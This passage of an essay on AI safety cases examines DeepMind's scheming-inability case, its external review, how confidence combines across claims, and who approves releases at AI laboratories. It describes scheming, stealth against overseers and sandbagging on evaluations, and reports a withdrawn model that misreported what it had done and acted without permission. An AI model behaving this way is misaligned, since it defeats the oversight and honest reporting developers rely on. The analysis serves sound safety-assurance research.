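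### The step that no branch owner checks

Even if every interface assumption has a guarantee behind it, the sub-claims still have to imply the parent claim. This is a separate claim, and it can be wrong for its own reasons, such as a missing branch. In the invented release, none of the three branches covers a staff member who wants to misuse the assistant.

The branches of a safety argument also interact. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software* includes an example in which a system's safety rests on a control function and a monitoring function. The argument has a goal for each function and a third goal, that the two are independent. Without the third goal, there could be good evidence for each function on its own even though a single fault could disable both. The argument for the invented release needs a similar claim, because the testers and the monitoring team might both have learned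 what counts as a dangerous question from the same two virologists.

None of the three owners is well placed to check this step, because each is responsible for only part of it. The author of the split is not ideal either, since he would have to notice something he has already overlooked. The company therefore needs another person to check it. She needs to know enough about each owner's field to understand exactly what that owner is promising, but she does not need to be able to redo the virology or the security testing.

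### Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) includes a safety case for using a model inside the company. The safety case addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so the researchers made an inability argument instead. They argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro were misaligned, meaning it had such goals, it could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm.

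The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people overseeing the model noticing. Situational awareness involves knowing facts about language models and about one's own deployment, using those facts to get things done, and looking for more of them. The structure, slightly simplified, is:

- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it were misaligned.
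  - Threat branch: to cause severe harm, the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
    - It would need the stealth because ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, and the company will oversee AI at least as well. Evidence: threat modelling and examples.
    - It would need the awareness. Evidence: expert consensus.
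  - Capability branch: the model lacks at least one of the two.
    - It lacks the stealth, because it does worse than humans on tasks that reflect the stealth real scheming would take. Evidence: stealth tests.
    - It lacks the awareness, because it fails tasks that any model with basic awareness would pass. Evidence: awareness tests.

If the threat branch is correct that severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. People who know how the company supervises its staff and software could judge the threat branch, while the capability branch needs people who know how to test models. The first group sets the two thresholds, "top human-level" and "basic", and the second has to test whether the model reaches them.

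Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the threat modelling covered three routes to severe harm: sabotage of code, research and decisions. There are five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tasks and failed most of the awareness tasks. The results for influencing people were less reassuring, since current models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Google later ran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

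In that report Google called this approach to misalignment exploratory and did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. This new category covers significant risks that may arise before a model reaches the company's critical thresholds. Google must assess the remaining risk from a model at this level before external or high-risk internal use, but the framework requires a supplemental safety case only at the critical levels. Google may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause harm through misalignment. That argument would concern the model's tendencies, unlike the 2025 case, which concerned capabilities.

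### How the outside reviewers worked

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the 2025 case and presented *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. The team had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case.

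They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2021. Its goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, throughout the argument, examine the theories behind its steps, and weigh how strongly the evidence supports each claim. They also build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

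Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. The group then examined the scope of the case, built its own model of the system and worked out for itself how severe harm could occur. Two reviewers checked the logic by taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. Two reviewers, possibly the same two, weighed the evidence by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They sorted the answers into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave no numbers because the judgements were subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise useful for understanding the evidence, but said its outputs were "not directly useful".

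Barrett and colleagues credit the method with bringing out important concerns, but their account suggests that much of the credit belongs to the reviewers' experience. Many of the eventual findings were already on the lists from the first reading, and the reviewers who knew more about AI and safety assurance had found more of them. Those reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may still have helped. But the paper does not compare the method with another, and Bloomfield, who co-wrote it, helped to create Assurance 2.0.

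### Problems inside the branches

The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters and labels each with the claim it challenges. One challenges the top claim, 11 challenge the threat branch and eight challenge the capability branch. DeepMind had already pointed out ten of the 20. The reviewers thought this was not enough, because DeepMind said its case would hold in the near future but did not estimate the risk that these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

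In the threat branch, the weakest claim was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. According to the diagram, threat modelling and examples would support this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which said that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company. They gave two counterexamples in which a single bad change got through normal controls without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

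The CrowdStrike example is strong, since a saboteur with the same access could presumably have done at least as much damage as the accident did. Knight Capital is a poor example, because its loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the minimum for severe harm. Neither case involves scheming, so DeepMind could answer by limiting its claim to covert sabotage. It would then have to argue separately that its models could not do severe harm by mistake.

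The evidence for expert consensus on situational awareness was also weak. DeepMind cited two works for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers accepted that both works treat it as important for deliberate deception, but neither work sets a minimum level, and one also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

In the capability branch, the reviewers doubted that the tests provided as much evidence as one would expect from their number. Nine of the 11 awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. The comparison with humans rested on a few noisy results.

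A further problem was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise a test might hide the ability the test is meant to find. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The reviewers concluded that the tests for both stealth and situational awareness moderately confirmed that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the ability that would matter in real use.

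### Problems between the branches

Nearly all the defeaters were labelled as belonging to one branch, but at least five of those 19 are about how the two branches fit together. Four of the five arise because the threat branch is about what an AI system could do when Google's staff use it, with tools, memory, stored information and other software around it, while the tests in the capability branch mostly measured the model by itself. When the reviewers drew their own model of the deployed system, it had 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them.

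This is a mismatched interface assumption like the one about the stolen password. The surrounding software might give a model information that it could not have found on its own, so a system could pass the threshold for situational awareness even though the model had failed every test. Even if the testers ran their tests perfectly and the threat modellers set the right thresholds, the conclusion would not follow. To fix this, DeepMind could test the whole system or limit the top claim to the model it tested.

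The fifth defeater, which DeepMind had also noted, is that the stealth tests use very different scenarios from the code and research sabotage that the threat branch describes. People who checked the two parts separately might find the tests well designed and the threats realistic, but miss this mismatch because they hadn't compared them.

The reviewers also objected to the way the two branches combine. DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacked stealth or that it lacked situational awareness. This reasoning is logically valid, but the conclusion then depends entirely on the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers argued that either might be enough by itself. They recommended claiming that the model lacks both, so that the conclusion would still hold if one were enough. DeepMind had already run both sets of tests, but this change would require each set to be convincing,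 and the reviewers thought neither was.

The diagram's top claim covered severe harm in general, but the text supporting it mostly discussed severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that it had meant the broader claim, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But then the argument depends heavily on oversight, which makes it a control argument, and DeepMind had presented it as an inability argument.

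There were gaps between this safety case and others that Google might write. Google's framework assessed misuse, AI research capabilities and misalignment separately, and the reviewers could not find where it dealt with combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. They also worried that one model could weaken the company's defences during its ordinary work, but that the harm would come only when a later model arrived. If nobody was responsible for checking how one model's work affected the safety of the next, each model's safety case could look sound and still miss this risk.

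### What the reviewers lacked and what they recommend

The reviewers worked mostly from published documents. When they lacked something, they usually had to supply their own version.

| What the reviewers lacked | What they did instead |
|---|---|
| The decision the case was meant to support | Judged it by the standard for a deployment decision |
| A definition of severe harm | Set their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
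| The boundary of the system | Drew their own model with 11 components |
| Who would use the model | Considered both DeepMind alone and all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| An analysis of how much rigour the risk required | Made their own estimate and concluded that it required a great deal |
| How oversight would work in practice | Wrote a counter-case arguing that DeepMind had not justified relying on it |

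The uncertainty about the decision matters most for judging the review. Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, but Google's framework described the approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was a research demonstration, it is unsurprising that some material, such as a log of hazards or a numerical target for risk, is missing. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind, and they praise the company for publishing a case clear enough to criticise. Their objection to the link between the tests and the deployed system applies whether or not the case was a research demonstration, because it concerns the logic of the argument.

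DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no response from the company to the individual criticisms, so it covers one round of what the reviewers think should be a longer exchange. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description before spending more time on it.

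Most of their recommendations to developers would make it easier to check how the parts of an argument connect. A developer should say which decision the case supports, exactly which version of which system it covers, and who will use that system and with what tools. The developer should also explain why each test is relevant to the claim it is meant to support, identify the weakest parts of the argument, and describe what evidence would overturn the conclusion and which changes would make the case invalid. DeepMind had limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers wanted measurable limits. Where a company has to keep evidence confidential, they suggest that it say what the evidence contributes to the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

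Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to look for ways to show that the system is unsafe. They also advise reviewers to list the ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, because a reviewer who starts from that list is likely to overlook whatever is missing from it. Four person-months for a single round of review is a lot for a company that wants to release a model quickly, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review would work.

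### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases more generally. They argue that researchers justify using safety cases for AI by citing their record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, but leave out much of what those industries do. They are right that if AI developers don't adopt those industries' methods, the record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. The record itself is also weaker than it sounds, since Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

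Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI developers tend to write a safety case at the end of development to justify a release, whereas engineers in established practice begin one when they start developing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They compare AI with aerospace, where the case for an engine's safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests with birds and propellers are only one part of it. An AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker case, because it has not shown why the model should be safe.

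They also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the notations. In one published CAE diagram, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. This partly confirms that the problem is common, though both groups come from the same tradition of safety engineering and could share its blind spots.

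Hilton and colleagues proposed separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a model. Feakins and colleagues object that the stages are too closely related for this, and that separate cases undermine the main benefit of a safety case, which is that it lets people assess the whole system. But no one person can check the whole system, so some division is unavoidable. The proposal from Feakins and colleagues also divides the work by stage. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. Under that goal they place two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each hazard has goals for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

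The difference is that all the stages belong to one argument, so somebody has to judge whether they are enough together. The diagram also has an element for confidence that the list of hazards is complete, but none for hazards that interact, so Barrett and colleagues' worry about a person misusing a scheming model would apply here too. The evidence in the diagram is hypothetical, with "X%" where results would go, and nobody can yet say whether a real case of this kind would be convincing.

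Feakins and colleagues want this argument to rest on continuous risk management. The developer would identify hazards, eliminate those it can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record each hazard and the actions taken against it in a hazard log. A risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. UK safety law requires this remaining risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the owner may stop when reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

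In a fuller version of their paper, they acknowledge that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe could make the severity seem infinite, and suggest that the UK principle eases the problem. The principle doesn't seem to help, because no cost is out of proportion to preventing an infinite loss. The risk owner would still need a finite limit, such as those that Clymer and Buhl and their colleagues suggest.

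The hazard log looks more useful, because it could connect branches that different teams own. In one example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer cannot remove all weapons-related material from its training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training can also make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If the weapons and sycophancy teams kept separate records, the weapons team could reduce its own risk and increase the sycophancy team's without either team noticing.

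## How doubt adds up and where to spend checking effort

A safety case can have an owner for every branch and a guarantee behind every interface assumption and still leave a lot of doubt, because any claim in it might be wrong for ordinary reasons. A tester misreads a score, or a hired team overlooks a server. Suppose the full case for the invented release has 40 supporting claims, each 99% likely to be right. (All the figures for the release in this section are invented too.)

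### Forty claims at 99%

A safety case's top claim may depend on 40 other claims, each made by a specialist who is 99% sure of it. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the probability that all 40 hold is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The executive then has about a one in three chance of approving a case with an error in it.

If 40 claims each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors may be related, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, 40%. It ranges from 1% if all the claims always fail together to 40% if no two ever do. An executive who doesn't know how the errors are related can therefore say only that the probability that all 40 claims hold is between 60% and 99%. To be sure that it is at least 95%, she would need an average doubt of no more than 0.125% per claim, or one error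 in 800.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in a much smaller argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a year before the review of DeepMind's scheming case. They applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They worked through the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three smaller ones, which are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within the next five, and that the company shuts the model down within one more. Each smaller claim rests on evidence and on a side-claim about that evidence, for example that the shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. That makes six parts, and the seventh is a side-claim that the steps follow one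 another without delay.

Barrett and colleagues gave the seven parts made-up probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about a 17% chance that all seven hold. Adding up the doubts instead came to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum for that chance was zero. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts does not need it. To reach 95% for this fragment alone, each part would have to be about 99.3% certain. Some parts are forecasts about people, such as whether executives would switch off a product when under pressure to keep it running, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of them.

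### Branches that back each other up

The 67% is too low for the invented release, because the monitoring is there in case the tests missed something. Suppose 15 of the claims support inability, 15 support monitoring and 10 support security, and that either inability or monitoring is enough as long as the security holds. Each branch of 15 holds with probability 86%, so if they fail independently, both fail about 2% of the time. The security branch holds with probability 90%, so the whole case has about an 89% chance of holding. This is higher because fewer claims have to be right at once, although each claim is as uncertain as before. More than four fifths of the remaining doubt comes from security, which has no backup.

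Mathematicians also rely on arguments that seem far too long to trust by this arithmetic. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that if each step has a one in 1,000 chance of error, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to fail than not. They attribute mathematicians' confidence to the fact that a proof uses many claims in several places, so its parts are connected by many routes. At an error rate of 1% per step, a single line of 20 steps fails 18% of the time, while two independent lines of ten steps to the same conclusion both fail only 0.9% of the time.

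Viteri and DeDeo modelled belief in 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and in four human texts, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the model, people believe a claim more if they believe the claims that support it or the claims that follow from it. When enough crossing paths connect the claims, making each step slightly more reliable sharply raises confidence across the whole network. At an error rate of 1% per step, average belief in the final result was above 90% for all 52 works, some of which had more than 20,000 claims.

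A safety case probably can't gain much of this confidence. The jump cannot happen in a simple chain or an ordinary tree, and engineers usually draw safety cases as trees. The model also describes what people come to believe, which may be false. In 1981, for example, group theorists were very confident in a proof that was missing a large part. If a company let a plausible conclusion strengthen its own premises, it would trust the tests more because everyone already thought the release was safe.

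Even a correct figure for confidence in the argument is not a figure for risk, since a release can turn out to be harmless although the case for it was flawed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two:

overall risk = (chance the argument is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the release would carry a yearly risk of one in ten million, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, if the argument is right, and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 89% confidence in the argument, the overall yearly risk is about one in 9,000. That is within the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggest but more than 1,000 times the limit in the sketch. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so the company would gain far more by checking the argument than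 by arguing for an even lower risk.

### What a clean check is worth

Suppose each of 1,000 claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a checker catches 80% of errors. About 50 of the claims will be wrong. The checker will catch about 40 of those and pass the other 10 along with the 950 sound ones, so about 1% of the claims that pass will be wrong. This assumes the checker never rejects a sound claim, but a few false alarms would hardly change the result.

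A checker who catches 20% of errors would leave the doubt at about 4%. His signature looks the same as a better checker's, so the company needs to know how often each checker catches errors. It could estimate this by planting known errors, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. If checkers who catch 80% of errors passed all 40 claims in the original case, the chance that all of them hold would rise from 67% to 92%.

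### Errors that reviewers share

A second reviewer should help, but less if she tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both. Suppose instead that half the time they miss exactly the same errors, because they trained in the same place or rely on the same manual. Then the share that gets past both is half of 20% plus half of 4%, or 12%.

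However many more reviewers like them the company hires, at least 10% of the errors will still get past all of them. A weaker reviewer who misses 40%, but for unrelated reasons, makes a better second reader, because only 8% of the errors would get past both her and the first reviewer.

Shared errors often come from a document that everyone used. Bloomfield and Rushby model a case where a program and the standard for marking its tests come from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the program may be wrong and still pass its tests. With illustrative numbers, incorrect programs pass 33% of the time, but only 13% if the developers first make sure the specification is easy to test against. In the invented release, the two virologists' account of what counts as dangerous plays the same role as the specification. Language models that check each other's work can also make correlated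 mistakes.

People who write a safety case together also share a motive, so Barrett and colleagues propose dedicated challengers to look for flaws in it. The writing team would first hold regular sessions attacking its own argument. Experts elsewhere in the company would then search for more flaws, followed by outsiders, and the team would revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the opposing biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out.

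They support the proposal with a review of a missile defence system, in which outside reviewers discovered that the system could launch by accident. One person involved credited the discovery to the reviewers' different mindset. This is a single case, and the comparison with a trial is imperfect because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer usually see much the same evidence, whereas an outside challenger may see far less than the company. Opposing motives also don't help catch a mistake that both sides make because they read the same textbook.

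### When separate panels' judgements can be combined

An executive who collects one probability from each specialist team would like to multiply them. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) gives conditions under which she can safely combine their judgements. In its example, one panel estimates how often food is poisonous and another estimates how often contamination gets past inspection. In a trial of 100 samples, 50 are poisonous and 50 would get past inspection, but only five fall into both groups. If each panel sees only its own total, multiplying their estimates gives a 25% chance that poisonous food reaches the public, whereas someone who saw the full results would estimate about 5%.

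In this example the separate panels are too pessimistic. But if 45 of the 100 samples had been both poisonous and undetected, the panels would have seen the same totals and still said 25%, when the right answer was about 45%. Such an underestimate is the more worrying error for the invented release, because an unusual way of asking a question might both get dangerous help from the assistant and get past the monitoring software.

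The panels must first agree on what the quantities are and how they relate. Leonelli and colleagues then prove that four conditions are enough, which in plain words are:

- The evidence that everyone shares, together with each panel's evidence about its own area, includes everything relevant that any panel holds.
- The evidence that a panel gathers about its own area tells nobody anything more about the other areas.
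- No panel has used evidence that another panel would also want for its own area.
- Given what everyone knows, learning the truth about one area would not change what anyone should believe about another.

If these hold, the executive gets the same answer as if she had seen and understood all the evidence herself. This would make her epistemic dependence much less troubling, although the answer could still be wrong if the evidence was poor.

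The invented release fails the last condition if the testers and the monitoring team used the same list of dangerous questions. Learning that the monitoring misses real attacks would suggest that the list was bad, which would lower confidence in the tests. The company could handle this by asking a third panel how likely the list is to be sound, then asking the other two panels how confident they would be if the list were sound and if it were not.

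### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

When two reviewers work separately, the company can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many in a second catch are already marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for flaws. Suppose one reviewer of the invented case finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so she seems to find about half of all flaws. Her 10 would then be about half of the total, so there would be about 20. Between them they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

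The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both reviewers are likely to find the obvious ones. Suppose five of the six shared flaws were so obvious that anyone would see them. Of the harder flaws, the first reviewer found seven and the second found five, with one in common. The same calculation gives 35 hard flaws, or 40 flaws in total, of which 24 have not been found. An estimate that depends on a single shared flaw is very rough, but the example shows that the simple figure can easily be too low. It can also be too high if the reviewers concentrated on different parts of the case, since they would have few flaws in common.

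The method is meaningful only if the reviewers work separately. In the review of DeepMind's scheming case, the outside team listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already pointed out. If those ten were all that DeepMind had raised, the formula gives an estimated total of 10 × 20 ÷ 10 = 20, which would leave none to find. But the reviewers had read DeepMind's paper, including the doubts it raised, so the overlap is weak evidence of how thoroughly they searched. No version of the method counts flaws that neither reviewer could have recognised, such as a badly chosen laboratory step when neither is a virologist.

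### The dispute over confidence numbers

Safety engineers disagree about whether to calculate confidence in a whole argument. In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (findings also published as a journal article in 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for doing so. They tried to reproduce each technique's own example, then looked for a case in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found such a case for nine of the 12.

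Bloomfield and Rushby recount several of these cases in their reply to the critique. In one, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on the list of hazards being complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Techniques that take averages give different results depending on how the claims are divided. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

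Multiplying the claims' probabilities has the opposite fault. Barrett and colleagues observe that a more thorough case tends to score lower simply because it has more claims. If a company replaced its 40 precise claims with ten vague ones and still called each 99% certain, its score would rise from 67% to 90%.

Graydon and Holloway's deeper objection is that hardly anyone had tested whether the techniques work. Proponents usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer, but a real test would have required a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service. Many practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one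 had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that in Assurance 2.0 the calculation comes last. Reviewers must first judge the argument logically sound and resolve every defeater or accept it as a negligible risk. A hazard list with 0.01% confidence would never get through that review. They also no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as general methods, because both give very low results for any large argument, almost regardless of its structure. The right formula now depends on how the claims relate to one another. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, they get these results:

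| How the three claims relate | Confidence in the claim they support |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how their errors are related | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and their errors are independent | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers a separate set of circumstances, all equally important | 85% |
| They address the same doubts, so the strongest does all the work | 90% |
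| They address the same doubts in independent ways | 99.7% |

(The 76% uses revised figures of 89% and 95% for the later claims, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.)

The choice of row is an expert judgement, and it can matter more than any likely disagreement about the three numbers. Averaging, in the fourth row, is right if only one of several circumstances will arise and each claim covers one of them. If the top claim needs all its supporting claims to be true, it cannot be more probable than the least likely of them, so an average will be too high. For the seven-day shutdown, where each step depends on the earlier ones, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was correct after all. The low figure Barrett and colleagues got was therefore fair for the probabilities they assumed.

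The reply deals with most of the implausible examples, since reviewers would reject those arguments before calculating anything. It doesn't provide the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in their testing model were "plucked from the air". They recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and to see where confidence is weakest, while keeping logical review as the main test. Barrett and colleagues also think the numbers are best used for comparison, and suggest that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic goal than a trusted overall figure.

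Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the starting probabilities less subjective. They asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as experts in 40 different roles and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its percentages were closer to how often the events happened. It then judged seven of eight defeaters in the cyber template more likely than not to be right, with probabilities from 62% to 73%. Ten runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is repeatable. But 50 copies of one model are far from 50 independent experts, and nobody knows the true answers for the defeaters.

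### Choosing the next check

A company with a few hundred hours left before a release can use rough numbers to decide what to check next, even if it would not trust them to decide whether to release. A check prevents harm only if the claim is wrong, the check detects the mistake, and the mistake would have mattered. Multiplying the two probabilities by the size of the harm gives the harm the check can be expected to prevent. Hours are scarce, so the company should compare checks by

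(consequence × doubt × chance of detection) ÷ hours

For the invented release, the comparison might look like this, with consequence on a scale where 100 is the harm from an unnoticed error in security.

| Check | Consequence | Doubt | Chance of detection | Hours | Value per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the Russian and Chinese training data | 5 | 30% | 90% | 20 | 6.75 |
| Have new virologists review the choice of steps | 20 | 10% | 60% | 30 | 4.0 |
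| Have a different team try to break in | 100 | 5% | 50% | 200 | 1.25 |
| Have a second tester re-mark the 60 tasks | 20 | 2% | 90% | 40 | 0.9 |

A security failure would have by far the largest consequences because no other safeguard backs it up. The data search still comes first because it is quick and likely to find a problem. With 250 hours, the company should do everything except the re-marking. With 100 hours, it has no time for the break-in attempt, even though that check would prevent more harm in total than any other. In that case, delaying the release would be better than using the spare hours for re-marking.

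The chance of finding an error depends on who does the checking. If the executive reads the virologists' review herself, she has almost no chance of finding a badly chosen step, so an hour of her checking is worth almost nothing, however serious the doubt. After a clean check has reduced the doubt from 5% to 1%, a second check that is equally good and independent is worth only about a fifth as much, and one by someone who would miss the same errors is worth nothing.

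Barrett and colleagues propose a similar ranking for defeaters. The company first deals with those that threaten the argument's logic or would force a major redesign. It scores each of the others by adding the probability that the defeater is right to the confidence the company would gain by refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort required. In their example, doubt about whether monitoring will notice new attacks in time scores 1.38, and doubt about whether executives will follow the shutdown procedure scores 0.85.

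Adding the probability to the effect is a mistake, even though the resulting order seems sensible here. A doubt that was 75% likely to be right but had no effect on the top claim would score 1.25 if it took the same effort as the monitoring doubt, well ahead of the doubt about executives. If the company multiplied the two terms instead, the irrelevant doubt would score zero. Barrett and colleagues allow the company to weight the terms and recommend testing how much the weights change the ranking, but the irrelevant doubt would still score above zero unless the probability were given no weight.

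### When somebody withdraws a result

Suppose that a month after the release the two virologists realise they misunderstood one of the hard steps, and withdraw their review. The company needs to know which claims depended on that review. In the outline of the case, the claim that the tasks cover the hard steps loses its evidence. The assistant's test scores are still accurate, but they no longer show that it cannot guide an untrained person. The security claim is unaffected.

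Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues describe them, a claim that has lost its support in this way counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top claim. These claims may still be true. Without the inability branch, the probability that the monitoring and security branches both hold would still be about 78%, compared with 89% for the whole case before. But the company would have to rewrite the argument before relying on those two branches alone, and decide whether to keep the assistant online in the meantime.

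The outline also doesn't show that the monitoring team trained its software on the same virologists' list of dangerous questions. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the diagram of an argument does not represent dependencies like this, so software cannot work them out from it. Someone has to record the people, data, software, documents and earlier results that each claim relied on. The company can then look up everything that used the withdrawn review and find the monitoring trial as well as the tests.

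The company can also withdraw a checker's approval of a claim. If it learns that a checker only skimmed, the chance of error in each claim he approved goes back up from 1% to 5%, and the record should list those claims.

The company should first check whatever the most other claims depend on. In the proofs that Viteri and DeDeo studied, most claims were used directly only a few times, but a small number were used hundreds of times more than average. Their model also suggests that doubt spreads less easily between clusters of closely linked claims than within them, which would help to limit the effects of withdrawing a claim. Nobody has shown that safety cases have the same pattern, but the virologists' list would be heavily used in this one. An error in the list could weaken the tests and the monitoring at once, so its consequence score before the release should have been much higher than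 the score for either branch alone.

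## Who writes, reviews and approves safety cases inside the laboratories

Someone has to record what each claim relied on, and someone has to be able to stop a release when the record shows a problem. In the invented release, a tester's scores reach the executive through the person who writes the case. The process has more steps at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and only parts of it are public. The three companies also use different names for the documents involved, many of which are looser than a full safety case.

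### OpenAI's route to a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a test suggests that a new model could help with serious cyberattacks, specialists write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

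The company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is well placed to notice when two parts of an argument don't fit together, because its members come from several functions. But they can't check most of the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists tests, outside research, market analyses, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for a risk assessment. The group can only advise, and if leaders reject its advice, the remaining protection is a board committee that is further from the evidence than the group or the leaders.

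In September 2026, test results did stop the release of a model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In a newspaper interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

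The cancellation is good evidence that a bad result can reach OpenAI's leadership. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model were dangerous but customers wanted it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the cancellation as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model.

### The break-up of the preparedness team

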